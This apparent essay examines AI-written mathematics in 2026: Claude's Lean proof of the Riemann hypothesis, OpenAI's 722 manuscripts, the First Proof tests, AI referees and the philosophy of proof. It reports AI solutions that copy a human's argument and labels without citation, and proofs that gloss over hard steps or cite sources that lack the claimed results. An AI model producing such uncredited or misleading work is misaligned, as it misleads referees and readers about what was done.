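Ravi Vakil, a Stanford professor and president of the American Mathematical Society, posted Masullo's draft at 18:18 UTC on 20 November, within minutes of Lean's kernel finishing its check of Alpöge's last file. In *Hurried Announcement*, Vakil (2026) explains that he was about to chair a long meeting of the Society and wanted to get the file out. He calls the manuscript a "proposed proof", written without AI, and reports that it was "so far looking good" after Brian Conrad had studied it for months. They had hoped to bring Masullo to Stanford for a year to polish the writing, then announce the result once enough people had read it. Vakil asked readers to check the draft, formalise it and fill any small gaps.

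The 940-page manuscript is called *The Music of the Primes*. APPSO's *黎曼猜想一夜被“证明”两次，人类和AI都没赢* (2026), an article from a Chinese technology outlet, outlines the manuscript's argument. The first six chapters, more than 300 pages, mostly develop an approach from John Tate's doctoral thesis, which rewrote the zeta function in terms of integrals. The argument also uses a formula by André Weil relating a sum over primes to a sum over zeros. In 1998 Alain Connes recast the formula in a more powerful form, but only for finitely many primes at a time.

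Masullo tries to extend Connes's version to all primes. He splits the central object into pieces, prime by prime, and argues that the pieces for all but finitely many primes contribute nothing. This leaves the case Connes had already worked out.

The last step departs furthest from earlier work, so an experienced referee would probably spend the most time on it. Earlier mathematicians did this calculation with a very fine notion of closeness between functions, under which every zero contributes to the formula. Masullo uses a coarse one, under which only zeros inside a narrow vertical strip contribute. He then narrows the strip towards the line where the real part is 1/2 and concludes that no zeros lie to the right of that line. A known symmetry rules out zeros on the left as well.

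Masullo has worked on the problem for 12 years. According to 大皖新闻, he writes that the draft contains all the central ideas and that many chapters are mature, but he and Conrad knew of scattered gaps. About eight hours after posting the file, Vakil added that several people had reported problems found with the help of different AI models. He said Masullo would have to resolve them before mathematicians could accept the proof, IANS reports. Number 10, which appears to rely on Scientific American, quotes Conrad as saying the manuscript was "undergoing major revision".

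Mathematicians were still working through the draft on 24 November, according to Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. None of these accounts identifies an error that cannot be fixed, and none reports that Masullo has fixed the problems. Frank Calegari, a number theorist who writes as Persiflage (2026), also received several AI analyses that claimed serious errors. He does not take them at face value in *Initial Thoughts on RH*, because ChatGPT often describes easily fixed mistakes as serious. The draft remains unverified and has known gaps, but nobody has shown that its method cannot work.

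### Conrad and Calegari

Conrad told The New York Times that it was "frankly completely outrageous" of Alpöge to release a proof he did not fully understand. His objection reflects the usual expectation that authors take responsibility for their arguments. Conrad also had a personal stake, because he was Masullo's doctoral adviser and had spent months on the manuscript that Alpöge's announcement overtook.

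Calegari disagrees. He assumes that Alpöge does not understand everything in the proof, and asks whether Alpöge should have thrown it in the trash for that reason. He thinks Conrad has in mind a time when a proof could exist only if its author understood it, which is no longer the case. He also denies that Alpöge is claiming credit in the traditional sense. Using an image from the mathematician Daniel Litt, he compares Alpöge to someone who has found a book containing a proof and taken it off a library shelf, so that everyone can now try to read it. After a reader criticised this wording, Calegari agreed that it suggested a lack of agency and admitted that he did not know how to judge the achievement.

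This reply is a convincing argument against suppressing the proof, but Alpöge could also have waited. Anthropic's mathematicians had examined the August result before publishing it. Waiting five days would have let him release the Sernau version, which is far easier to handle. Still, outsiders used those days well. Rubinstein began his guide within a day of the release, which he could not have done if Anthropic had kept the files private.

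One of Calegari's readers compared the proof to the classification of finite simple groups, which mathematicians accept although no single person understands all of it. But people wrote the papers in the classification and could normally answer questions about their own parts. On 20 November, it was not clear that anyone could do the same for most of Alpöge's code.

Calegari also criticises Vakil. He does not object to Masullo's publishing the draft, but he thinks Vakil implicitly lent it his authority as president of the American Mathematical Society. Vakil did not claim to speak for the Society or guarantee the proof, writing that he "really" hoped it worked. But he says in his first sentence that he was at one of the Society's meetings, and he vouches for Conrad's judgment. Calegari complains that the post set up a battle between humans and machines in the press. Some coverage did present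 it that way, and IANS described "a rare contest" between the two approaches.

Calegari had another reason for caution. He writes that around 2017 there were rumours that Masullo, then a doctoral student, was claiming proofs of GRH and several other major open problems, including the Birch and Swinnerton-Dyer conjecture. Calegari has never met Masullo and tells readers to take this "with a massive grain of salt". Hearsay is not a sound basis for judging the manuscript. If accurate, the rumours would justify some extra doubt before reading it, but Conrad presumably knew his own student's history when he chose to spend months on the draft.

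### The share offering

According to a news report that Gibbons links to, Alpöge made his announcement one day after Anthropic's initial public offering. Alpöge denies a commercial motive. In his note he writes that the timing was "subject to a constraint to respect", which he had discussed with Anthropic's leadership, according to Torres.

So the company's leaders knew about the announcement and had discussed its date. The constraint may have been a limit on what staff could announce around the share offering. Companies often set such limits, and one would fit both the note and the denial, but this is only a guess. Because the news came out after the offering, it could not have raised the price at which the company had already sold its shares, which counts against that motive. It could still have raised the price at which investors traded them afterwards, so the dates alone don't rule out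 a financial motive.

### The two submissions compared

The two releases called for very different kinds of checking.

| | Alpöge and Claude | Masullo |
|---|---|---|
| Released on 20 November | About 17.4 million lines of Lean and a four-page note | A 940-page draft |
| Claim | The Riemann hypothesis, and GRH for Dirichlet L-functions | GRH for a somewhat wider family |
| Who can check it | Anyone with a large computer, once an expert has confirmed the statement | Specialists with months to spare |
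| Time taken | About a day | Months so far, though readers using AI reported problems within about eight hours |
| What a successful check would establish | The exact formal statements follow from Lean's axioms | Experts find the written argument convincing |
| What a reader learns | That the theorems are true, with only a partial account of why | A proposed reason, which may still fail |

The fast check needed more memory than most readers' computers have. Sutherland recommends roughly 100 gigabytes for the full procedure, although con-leche alone needs about half that. Still, a university can buy or borrow such a computer more easily than it can find another person with Conrad's expertise.

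Most of these differences come from the form of the two proofs, not from who wrote them. If someone formalised Masullo's argument, as Vakil asked, a computer could check it just as quickly. An AI-written prose proof would need the same slow reading as Masullo's, and Alpöge's 250,000-page draft would have taken far longer to read.

### How accurate is the article's opening?

Gibbons correctly reports how long Masullo had worked on the problem and that he and Conrad expected to need another year. But she presents that year as extra double-checking of a high-profile result, when Masullo and Conrad also knew of gaps they still had to fill. The opening also doesn't mention the problems that readers reported on the first day. Someone who read only the opening could easily think that Alpöge had narrowly beaten a finished proof.

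Her phrase "proved the conjecture" is imprecise, because Alpöge proved the original hypothesis and a narrower generalisation than the one in Masullo's draft. The difference matters little for her argument about checking.

She called the decision not to wait longer "unusual," which is partly right. Mathematicians often release proofs before anyone has refereed them, as Perelman and Wiles did, but both men could explain their arguments. Releasing a complete formal proof with no readable account was much more unusual than releasing it early.

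The article's opening mentions only that the code "worked when run". It leaves out the certificate that the Lean and Mathlib communities issued twelve days before Popular Science republished the article.

Gibbons's estimate that a person would need years to dig through the code is reasonable for the original files. Reading them at one line a second, eight hours a day, would take about 600 days. The readable edition that Sernau posted eight days before the article's republication would take less than two weeks at the same pace. Understanding either version would take much longer than reading it, and the computer scientist Scott Aaronson also expects mathematicians to need years to distil the ideas, according to Torres.

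## How much AI-written mathematics is arriving, and can people check it?

Dozens of people compiled Alpöge's files within a day of his announcement. They had one proof to check, and the problem was famous enough to attract volunteers. Six weeks earlier, OpenAI had published 722 manuscripts in one day, many on problems that few specialists can judge.

### The October release

OpenAI put the 722 manuscripts in a public code repository on 6 October 2026. They report progress on 372 problems in geometry, algebra, computer science and other subjects, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). Some claim a full solution and others a partial one. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that the company had given an internal model about 4,000 problems.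 It therefore published manuscripts on roughly one in eleven of them.

Some of the claims are very strong. One paper concerns a weakened form of the Riemann hypothesis, which would keep the zeros of the zeta function away from the edge of the region where they can lie. Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers University wrote that a person who had done this would get "an instant Fields Medal".

OpenAI's release affected mathematical fields very unevenly. Hugo Duminil-Copin found that OpenAI claimed to have proved every major open problem he had ever mentioned in public. Calegari (2026) quotes him in *Mathematics has changed. Let's act like it*, but thinks the release made "barely a dent" on the general problems of the Langlands program. The unevenness matters for checking because a number theorist with time to spare cannot easily referee a paper in Duminil-Copin's field.

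OpenAI reports in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* that the average result took as much computing as about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro. These hours measure computing, not elapsed time. The total is about 1,100 hours if a "result" is one of the 372 problems, or about 2,200 if it is a manuscript. Both totals may leave out the roughly 3,600 problems on which the company published nothing. If those also took about three hours each, the whole effort used about 12,000 hours.

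Fewer than half of the manuscripts came with a computer check. Signal Desk's *‘Pure insanity’* (2026), which summarises a report in The Verge, reports 300 results with Lean proofs, or about 42% of the manuscripts left after the first withdrawals. The Xena Project counted only about 250 of these where the code stated the paper's main theorem. If each result corresponds to one paper, that is 35% of the release.

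The first errors came to light within a day. On 7 October, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because a sign error invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction that the other two relied on. The company also revised 14 others within days, according to Liu (2026) in *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research*. These 17 manuscripts are 2.4% of the release, but most of the papers had probably not been read carefully by then.

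OSVerify, a tool built by a group that includes the Stanford mathematician Shurui Liu, uses one AI agent to propose errors in a proof and another to decide whether each is real. It found a nontrivial mistake in each of eleven OpenAI preprints on central problems. Experts confirmed the mistakes, which OpenAI's internal review had missed. The main conclusions still held after revision, as they usually do when human authors make slips. The eleven preprints are not a random sample, and the account comes from the tool's developers. Even so, the result suggests that the 17 manuscripts OpenAI corrected in the first days are a small part of those that need correcting.

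Missing credit is harder to count. Calegari sees "some tremendous ideas" in the October papers but calls them "atrociously written" and says they violate mathematicians' expectations about attribution. Scientific American reported more specific complaints about OpenAI's ten August results. Experts who had studied the results said two of the most exciting ones used ideas from recent papers without properly citing those papers. OpenAI had announced that the problems had "seen no progress on the main result for at least a decade".

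Poor writing also makes the papers slow to check. Melissa Lee says in Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) that a senior colleague tried to read the paper on one of his favourite problems. He told her it would have gone "straight into the bin" if he had received it as a journal editor.

A referee can normally ask the author to explain a confusing step. As Benjamin Friedman points out in Proofs and Prompts, the October papers name only "OpenAI" as their author. The company set up a procedure for revisions and published summaries of the model's reasoning for 10 results. For the other results, readers have no summary and no named person to ask. The papers also skipped the stage when authors reread their own work, which is when most errors are found, according to one of Greiffenhagen's editors.

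### Papers and conference submissions

The October release alone contained nearly seven times as many papers as the Journal de l'École polytechnique received in all of 2024. Ordinary authors are using AI too. By late November, about half of new mathematics papers disclosed some contribution from AI, according to Quanta Magazine's *What does authorship mean in the age of AI?* (2026).

Authors may disclose very different uses of AI. According to the disclosure in Liu's notes, AI tools generated the tables and figures, corrected grammar and helped find references, while the views and most of the writing are Liu's own. The figure therefore does not mean that AI wrote half of the new papers or found half of the new proofs. It also excludes authors who used AI without disclosing it.

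Submissions to STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, are a better measure of how much more there is to review. The public list for the 2027 conference showed 1,665 submissions in November 2026, although new rules limit each author to five. The program committee writes in *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026) that the two previous editions drew about 800. Submissions therefore roughly doubled if that means 800 each, or quadrupled if it means 800 in total. Doubling is the safer reading, and even that is a large increase for reviewers to absorb in one year. The committee says that AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them, but we can't tell from the total how many of the extra papers were written that way.

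### First Proof

A company's published successes do not show how often its model fails. Academic mathematicians ran an experiment called First Proof to assess AI models independently.

In February 2026, eleven mathematicians published ten statements from their own research. They had proved each one in at most five pages but had not made the proofs public. Anyone could try to prove the statements with any AI system for a week, and then the mathematicians released their own proofs. Participants discussed their attempts on a message board. Nobody formally graded the attempts or verified how much people had helped the AI systems.

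Liu reports that experts judged about five of the ten solutions from OpenAI's internal model to be correct. A majority of assessors accepted six from Aletheia, a Google DeepMind research agent. OpenAI acknowledged in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that correctness on such problems is "hard to establish without expert review".

*First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes the second round, which the organisers controlled much more tightly. They collected new problems with unpublished proofs of up to eight pages. Several leading models tried each problem for up to 30 minutes. The organisers dropped one problem because a model immediately reduced it to a known result, and another because a model found a paper from which the answer followed quickly. The models solved none of the remaining ten problems in these trials.

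Four systems then took the test: OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.5 Pro and three programs that call publicly available models. Teams from ETH Zurich and Aarhus, UCLA, and Princeton built the three programs. The organisers ran all four systems themselves, allowing each 24 hours and no human help. One system was missing an answer because of a technical fault, which left 39 solutions of at most 12 pages each.

Thirty specialists refereed the solutions, mostly at a two-day meeting at Harvard. The organisers replaced the systems' names with animal names. Two or three referees reported on each solution and rated it as essentially flawless, in need of minor revisions, in need of major revisions, or deserving rejection.

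Seven of the ten problems received at least one solution in the top two categories. For two more, the best attempt needed major revisions. No system made substantial progress on the remaining problem, which was in metric geometry. The best system got six or seven problems basically right, according to Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet*. One solution took a route that the problem's human author had not found, and the referees were impressed.

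The systems did best when a problem resembled published work. Three of them solved a discrete geometry problem by adapting a proof that the problem's author had published for a similar question. Several of those solutions reused his terminology, and even the labels in his argument, without citing him. The organisers write that a human who submitted such a solution would have been accused of plagiarism.

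OpenAI has released several newer models since June, so these scores are probably out of date. They also measure something different from the October release, because the First Proof systems had to submit an answer to every problem, while OpenAI could choose which results to publish. First Proof's organisers planned a third round for August to October 2026.

### Why fluent mistakes take longer to find

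Riehl gives two examples of faulty AI mathematics. In the first, a student asked Google's model Gemini whether the orthogonal matrices form a subspace of the square matrices. A matrix is a grid of numbers, and it is orthogonal if flipping it across its diagonal gives its inverse. A subspace must contain the zero matrix. Gemini defined both terms correctly, but answered yes and gave three false reasons. One was that the zero matrix is orthogonal. It has no inverse, so a reader who knows the definitions can reject this answer in seconds.

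Riehl's second example is a clearly written argument with a subtle error of the sort an optimistic human mathematician might make. Its conclusion is as false as Gemini's, but the reader can't tell that from the style. Riehl edits a journal in a field where papers are long and technical, and she is "extremely concerned" about this kind of submission. One minor error can reverse an argument's conclusion, so a nearly correct proof may be no more useful than a bad one.

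A referee can return a clumsy proof at the first bad line. A fluent proof with one hidden mistake takes more work to check, because the referee must read as far as the mistake and then make sure that it is a real error and not a misreading.

Suppose ten papers arrive, six of them are wrong, and each takes 40 hours to read in full. If the referees can spot each wrong paper within an hour, they spend 166 hours in total. If the wrong papers read as well as the correct ones, they may need up to 400 hours, including 240 on papers that the journal will reject.

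Riehl adds that human mathematicians are careful about claiming to have a proof. That caution keeps many bad proofs away from referees. An author who submits whatever a model produces removes this protection, even if the model is right as often as people are.

The First Proof reports partly support her. Referees found that AI solutions tended to treat routine steps in meticulous detail and gloss over the hardest ones. An expert who turns first to the hard step, as many of Greiffenhagen's interviewees do, should notice this quickly. But some solutions justified a key claim by "standard arguments", a phrase that honest authors also use to save space. Others cited papers that did not contain the results in question, and a referee can discover this only by finding and reading the cited paper.

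### The hours needed to check 722 manuscripts

If each of the October manuscripts took a full working week of 40 hours to referee, all of them would take 28,880 hours, or about 16 people working full time for a year. If the model used the equivalent of 2,200 hours, each hour of its time created 13 hours of work for referees. With the other estimates of model time, that figure ranges from about 2 to 26 hours.

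Forty hours is four to five times the average that Greiffenhagen's interviewees reported. It may still be reasonable for badly written papers on major problems, since Granville needed weeks for one long paper by authors he trusted. If First Proof's 30 referees worked eight hours on each day of the Harvard meeting, they spent 480 hours on 39 solutions, or about 12 hours on each. But those solutions were short, and each statement already had a human proof.

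Related manuscripts may also take less time to check together than separately. Finding one sign error, for example, was enough to rule out all three withdrawn papers. If 40 hours were enough to check all the papers on each problem, the total would fall to 14,880 hours.

If every manuscript had a complete Lean proof, computers would check the steps, and people would read only the formal statements and the exposition. The August counterexample to Connes's conjecture needs about four hours of this reading. At four hours for each of the 722 statements, the total would be 2,888 hours, a tenth of the original figure.

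One reading is not enough, though, because even careful reviewers miss mistakes in formal statements, as Browning and colleagues did. They report that FormalConjectures, a public collection of 3,604 Lean statements, had needed 511 corrections by 2 October 2026. Having a second person read every statement would add another 2,888 hours. Spending eight hours on each paper to read its exposition and check its citations would add 5,776 more.

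| Assumption | Hours per manuscript | Total hours |
|---|---|---|
| Prose proofs, full refereeing | 40 | 28,880 |
| Prose proofs, one refereeing for each of the 372 problems | about 21 on average | 14,880 |
| Prose proofs, at First Proof's pace | about 12 | about 8,900 |
| Formal proofs, statement read once | 4 | 2,888 |
| Formal proofs, statement read twice, exposition read once | 16 | 11,552 |
| As released, with about 250 main theorems checked in Lean | 16 or 40 | 22,880 |

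The last row is closest to what OpenAI published. Its Lean proofs save only about 6,000 hours, a fifth of the total, because people would still have to referee the other 472 papers in full. Lean proofs for those papers would save far more time than any improvement in how people read the statements.

Formal proofs help most with long papers. A 200-page paper and a 10-page one can prove theorems whose statements are equally long, so confirming what was proved may take no longer for the 200-page paper. Understanding its argument still takes more time, and the eight hours allowed here would not be enough for a paper that experts find unintelligible.

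Journals may not review a paper faster just because its proofs have been formally checked. Riehl and her co-authors submitted an 87-page paper together with proofs checked in Agda, another proof assistant. When she gave her talk, they were still waiting for a referee's report.

### AI systems as referees

AI can also check prose. Liu estimates that OSVerify takes one to five hours to review a paper, so it could review the whole October release by running for at most about 3,600 hours. Several copies could run at once, which makes this far easier to arrange than 28,880 hours of expert attention.

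Such a system still lets many wrong proofs through. OSVerify's developers tested it on 94 AI solutions to First Proof problems, 59 of them wrong, and allowed it to reject at most 5% of the correct ones. Running on a deliberately weak model, it caught 58% of the wrong solutions, or 62% after extra training. A vote among 16 answers from the same model caught 36%. A single verdict from the model caught none, because the model could meet the 5% limit only by passing every solution.

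Stronger models do better, but they can also miss errors repeatedly. Liu and two colleagues used AI to prove the Manin constant conjecture, a number theory problem that had been open for more than 55 years. Three AI systems found nothing wrong with an early draft in twelve rounds of checks. OSVerify then found an error that affected three places in the paper. In another case, three AI reviews passed a proof before OSVerify found a mistake that broke it. The tool's developers chose these examples, which therefore provide little evidence of how often OSVerify itself fails. But the examples do show that several clean AI reviews should not reassure an author much, especially if the systems tend to miss the same things.

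The developers of *K2-Horizon* are building a better test, MathErrataBench, which measures how well models find problems in research papers. Some earlier tests used errors that researchers had planted, which can be unlike the mistakes authors make.

For now, an AI referee is most useful for a first read of a paper. If it points to a specific error, an expert can check that objection much faster than they can read the whole paper. If it reports no errors, the expert still has to do most of the checking.

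### Who does the checking?

Much of the work falls on mathematicians outside the companies. In September 2026, a group of them objected to the Caltech Mathathon, an event due to begin on 30 October where participants would prompt AI models to try to solve open problems. Anthropic and OpenAI had agreed to supply $2 million in AI credits. Their *Open Letter about the Mathathon* gives a figure of $20,000 per participant, which implies about 100 participants.

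The signatories complain that after each new AI result, mathematicians have to verify it, explain it and sometimes discredit it. They write that this work "goes uncompensated, uncredited, and unacknowledged". They expected the Mathathon to add to this work, because undergraduates might not have the expertise to check what they produced, and the rules did not require them to write up their results on arXiv. Caltech doctoral students were the first to sign, and Peter Scholze was among the professors who joined them.

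Some signatories had suggested ways to restructure the event. They call the organisers' responses "inadequate and unacceptable" and ask them to cancel it. The letter gives only the signatories' side of the exchange. It also calls the claim that AI can solve conjectures faster than people "empirically dubious", but the results of October and November have since made that judgment out of date.

Their complaint about credit does not apply to every result, because a famous result can support a separate paper by the people who check it. In May, an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture by Paul Erdős about distances between points in the plane. Nine mathematicians verified and explained the argument, and published their account under their own names. Someone who spends a week finding a repairable gap in a less prominent manuscript has much less to publish.

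Referees have always been volunteers. The arrangement works because the people who submit papers also review them. A company that only submits papers uses reviewers' time without reviewing anything in return. At the Journal de l'École polytechnique's rate, OpenAI's 722 manuscripts would need about 1,700 quick opinions and reports. DeMillo and Lipton, who call the release "industrial pollution", argue that human attention will run out before readers can separate the good papers from the bad.

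In its October announcement, OpenAI promised to pay for workshops, conferences and special programmes on understanding major results produced by AI. That money could support the people who explain the most important papers, but OpenAI did not promise in the announcement to pay those who check the rest. An advisory group of mathematicians, which OpenAI had recently helped to assemble, asked AI developers to stop testing advanced problems on proprietary models. This would have slowed the arrival of AI-written mathematics, but OpenAI declined, saying it was important to continue so that it could develop better tools for mathematics and the other sciences.

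## Must someone understand a proof before it counts?

Some AI-written proofs may never find a reader who understands them. Gibbons writes that mathematicians expect at least the author of a proof to understand it, and Alpöge apparently did not understand all of his. Whether this matters depends on an argument that people have made in several forms:

1. People come to believe a theorem by reading its proof, criticising it, generalising it and using it.
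2. A computer check cannot take the place of that work.
3. So a proof that nobody understands does not yet count.

### The 1979 paper

*Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (De Millo, Lipton and Perlis, 1979) gives a well-known account of how people come to believe theorems. The three computer scientists were arguing against program verification, which aims to prove formally that software meets its specification. Its supporters wanted programming to be more like mathematics, but the paper argues that mathematicians themselves do not get their confidence from long chains of formal logic.

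In their account, a proof is a message that a mathematician shares first with colleagues and then with a wider audience. Readers who accept the proof restate it in their own terms, which produces new versions. Carl Friedrich Gauss found at least half a dozen proofs of quadratic reciprocity, a theorem about the remainders that square numbers leave when divided by primes, and by 1979 there were over fifty. Other mathematicians generalise the theorem or use it in larger proofs, and they grow more confident in it if no contradiction follows. When Paul Cohen used a technique called forcing in 1964, hardly anyone understood it. Others then restated it in algebraic terms and connected it with familiar ideas in logic, and by 1979 graduate students in set theory routinely studied it.

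The authors cite an estimate of 200,000 new theorems a year and say that mathematicians ignore most of them. Even careful readers can miss mistakes. An American and a Japanese group once announced contradictory results about the same homotopy group, an object that topologists use to study spaces. They exchanged proofs, and neither group found a mistake in the other's, though each had every reason to look for one. A third group later supported the American result. A formal proof of either result would have settled the question. Riehl describes an ideal in which any reader could reproduce a proof and understand why the result is true, and she acknowledges that this ideal is sometimes not met.

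The three authors were poor forecasters who thought fully automated verification was "out of the question". They cited an estimate that a formal proof of one of Srinivasa Ramanujan's conjectures would need about two thousand pages, even if it assumed set theory and elementary analysis. Claude's formal proof of Fermat's last theorem has 13 million lines, and Hales reports that a group at Meta has used AI to translate large parts of 26 textbooks.

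Their other reason for doubting verification was that nobody would read the results or run into a friend's office to share one. Kallel and El Louadi think this point survives the success of proof assistants, because trust in a theorem comes from its readers and an unreadable proof has no readers. A *Letter to the Editor* in the same journal complained that the paper offered a false choice between ignoring verification and believing in it naively. Mathematicians now combine computer verification with human reading, as with the Riemann hypothesis, where computers checked the steps and people read the statement.

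### Who checks the definitions?

In November 2026, DeMillo and Lipton applied the 1979 argument to OpenAI's October release, raising three objections they call specification, regress and utility.

Specification means translating a conjecture into a formal statement, and the translation can be wrong. One example is Leonhard Euler's formula for solids with flat faces, V − E + F = 2, where V, E and F are the numbers of vertices, edges and faces. A cube has 8 vertices, 12 edges and 6 faces, and 8 − 12 + 6 = 2. Euler assumed that a solid has no holes or internal cavities. V − E + F is 0 for a picture frame, and 16 − 24 + 12 = 4 for a cube with a smaller cube hollowed out inside it. Mathematicians needed another hundred years to find a definition that excludes such cases.

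This example supports formal statements more than it counts against them. Euler and his readers could leave the definition vague because their proofs were informal. Anyone who states the formula in Lean must first define a polyhedron. If the definition allowed picture frames, the theorem would be false and would have no correct proof.

A definition can also be too narrow, and the kernel will not detect this. People have to check the definitions, and the amount of work varies widely. Kallel and El Louadi report that OpenAI's August statement of a result in Ramsey theory, a branch of combinatorics, needs only 3 new definitions. Another, on the closest vector problem, needs 40, including its own version of the Turing machine, a standard mathematical model of a computer. The statement of the Riemann hypothesis needed no new definitions.

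DeMillo and Lipton are right that people must check definitions, but they predict that this work will never end. They write that formal provers "will always report FAILED" for truly interesting theorems, but Lean accepted a proof of the Riemann hypothesis the same month.

### Who checks the checker?

The objection they call regress is that proof-checking software must itself be checked. A mathematician who relies on a Lean proof must trust the kernel, the compiler that built it and the operating system underneath. They cite Ken Thompson's 1984 warning that reading a program's source code is not enough, because the tools that compile it may be untrustworthy.

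They also include the AI model's reasoning, which nobody has to trust once the kernel has checked the finished proof. They treat OpenAI's withdrawals as evidence that its automated process is fragile, which may be true of the informal proofs. But according to the Xena Project, the three withdrawn papers had no Lean code.

Computer checking always requires trusting some software, but human referees also have to trust earlier papers and the people who checked them. The practical answer is to use several independent checkers. *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (2026) quotes the number theorist Peter Swinnerton-Dyer, who recommended this in 1970 after using a computer to settle a question about a numerical constant. He wanted someone else to attack the problem with a different program on a different machine, and he thought mathematicians should describe such work as they would an experiment.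 The Riemann proof has passed a similar test with several kernels.

DeMillo and Lipton also warn of a "Single Point of Collapse", where one unsound result in a shared library could undermine everything built on it. A shared library concentrates that risk, but it also makes repair easier. After fixing a bug in a kernel, developers can recheck all of Mathlib within minutes, which nobody can do with the printed literature.

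### What use is an unreadable proof?

Even if the definitions are right and the checker works, DeMillo and Lipton ask, "So what?" A machine-checked proof that nobody can read gives people one bit of information, verified or not verified. They compare this to knowing the trillionth digit of π. In their view, a proof is useful because people can apply its methods elsewhere.

Knowing only that a theorem is true can still be useful. In 1976 Gary Miller devised a fast test for prime numbers that is certain to be right if the generalized Riemann hypothesis holds for Dirichlet L-functions. Michael Rabin's version of the test doesn't depend on this hypothesis but has a tiny chance of error. Alpöge and Claude have now proved the hypothesis, so Miller's test is certain to be right whether or not anyone understands their proof. The practical gain is small, because mathematicians have had another fast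 test with this guarantee since 2002.

DeMillo and Lipton point out that a theorem of the form "if the hypothesis is true, then…" is valid whether or not anyone proves the hypothesis. But someone using Miller's test wants to know whether a number is prime, and they cannot learn that from the conditional theorem alone.

Their objection is harder to answer when mathematicians need to decide what to study next. Cohn argues in *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics* (2026) that people who lack crucial understanding cannot work out what they need to know. *Correctness, Artificial Intelligence, and the Epistemic Value of Mathematical Proof* (Weatherall and Wolfson, 2024) describes a related thought experiment from 1999, in which Yehuda Rav imagined an oracle that could tell mathematicians whether any statement was true. Rav thought the oracle would doom mathematics, because people invent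 methods and concepts while they search for proofs. Alpöge's code gives mathematicians more than the oracle would, since it contains every step of an argument they can study.

DeMillo and Lipton suggest that AI companies could show a result deserves attention by presenting it at an American Mathematical Society meeting. The society accepts all reasonable abstracts for talks, so a company could submit one and send someone to explain the proof and take questions. Tao proposes a similar rule for publication. He says authors should be able to give a clear, expert-level talk on their result, and that a proof no human can explain is incomplete even if a computer has verified it.

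### Proofs that people can share

In *After Math*, De Toffoli and Duede (2026) distinguish two notions of proof: a logical one, which a machine can check, and an intelligible one, which gives people ideas they can grasp, pass on and use. A genuine proof has to satisfy both. The two used to go together because nobody could write an enormously complicated logical proof without first grasping some of the ideas that made the theorem true. AI systems can now produce the first without the second.

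To support this, they quote the Clay Mathematics Institute on why a proof matters for the Navier–Stokes problem: "Because a proof gives not only certitude, but also understanding." They also criticise the opposite fault, insight without a complete proof. William Thurston had a major insight about three-dimensional spaces but left his proofs incomplete, and Jaffe and Quinn warned in 1993 that such work could become a "roadblock rather than an inspiration".

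In their essay on the Riemann proof, De Toffoli and Duede add that a proof must be shareable. Mathematicians often trust one another in practice, but a proof allows any of them, in principle, to check the result for themselves. One expert must therefore be able to explain the argument to another.

This account explains why most experts reject Mochizuki's proof of the abc conjecture. He says he understands it but has not managed to share that understanding widely. The account fits less easily with the classification of finite simple groups, whose proof people understand only in parts. It is harder still to apply to a proof in which a computer did work that no person has followed.

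### The four-colour theorem

Alfred Kempe published a proof of the four-colour theorem in 1879. People could read it and learn from it, but it was wrong. De Millo and colleagues note that it stood for eleven years before Percy Heawood found a fatal flaw. Heawood then used Kempe's method to prove that five colours are enough.

A student can follow the plan of the proof that Appel and Haken completed in 1976. Suppose that some maps need five colours, and take one with the fewest countries. Appel and Haken showed that this map must contain at least one of a set of configurations, which are small groups of neighbouring countries. They then used a computer to show that it cannot contain any of them. For each configuration, one can replace the group with something smaller, colour the new map with four colours, and use that colouring to colour the original with four. Such a map therefore cannot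 exist.

The computer's part of the proof took more than a thousand hours, and nobody could check it by hand. In 1979 the philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued that accepting the theorem meant changing the concept of proof, because part of the argument depended on a kind of experiment.

The proof of the four-colour theorem only partly meets De Toffoli and Duede's standard. People can understand the plan and explain it to each other, but they cannot follow all the cases, and working through them would not show anyone why the number is four. Mathematicians accepted the theorem anyway. The shorter 1996 proof still needed a computer, and Hales lists the theorem among those that now have formal proofs. If every part of a proof had to be intelligible, the theorem would still have no proof after 50 years, which few mathematicians would accept.

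De Toffoli and Duede could reply that people only need to understand the plan. That would be reasonable, and it would still separate the four-colour proof from Alpöge's code, because experts could not make sense of even his sketch when it appeared. *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* similarly contrasts a long proof that someone understands in every part with OpenAI's Navier–Stokes certificate of 8 September, which people had understood "so far, in no part from the text itself". But if understanding the plan is enough, intelligibility is a matter of degree and cannot sharply separate proofs from other arguments.

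### Separating validity from understanding

The opposing view is that validity and understanding were always separate, even though they usually came together. Hilbert's definition of a formal proof, which Nesterov quotes, does not mention a reader. De Millo and colleagues themselves quote Bourbaki, a group of mostly French mathematicians, who held that someone who has only checked each step of a proof has not understood it.

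sunshowers argues that separating the two is the purpose of a system like Lean. By contrast, *Truth Without Comprehension* (2025) treats the arrival of proofs that no human can inspect as the start of a crisis in mathematics.

Sunshowers also passes on a distinction between a certificate, which a machine can verify, and a proof, which people can comprehend. In these terms, mathematicians have a certificate for the Riemann hypothesis but not yet a full proof. De Toffoli and Duede could accept that description, and so could most users of Lean, so they disagree partly about what the word "proof" means.

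Weatherall and Wolfson argue that a formally correct proof can be worthless, for example if it proves something trivial, and that an incorrect proof can be valuable, as Kempe's was.

If a certificate comes first, people can still work to understand the proof later. Cutts (2026) writes in *AI is turning math into a science* that mathematicians are used to being both telescope and astronomer. With AI as the telescope, they may increasingly study results they did not find themselves.

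### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

A result from October 2026 shows how quickly this can happen. A satisfiability problem is to decide whether n variables can be set to true or false so that a logical formula comes out true. Trying every combination takes up to 2ⁿ attempts, or about a billion for 30 variables. The Exponential Time Hypothesis, as Cook (2026) explains in *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False*, is that the worst cases take exponential time. For 3-SAT, a standard version of the problem, this means there is some constant c > 0 such that every algorithm needs at least about 2ᶜⁿ steps on some inputs.

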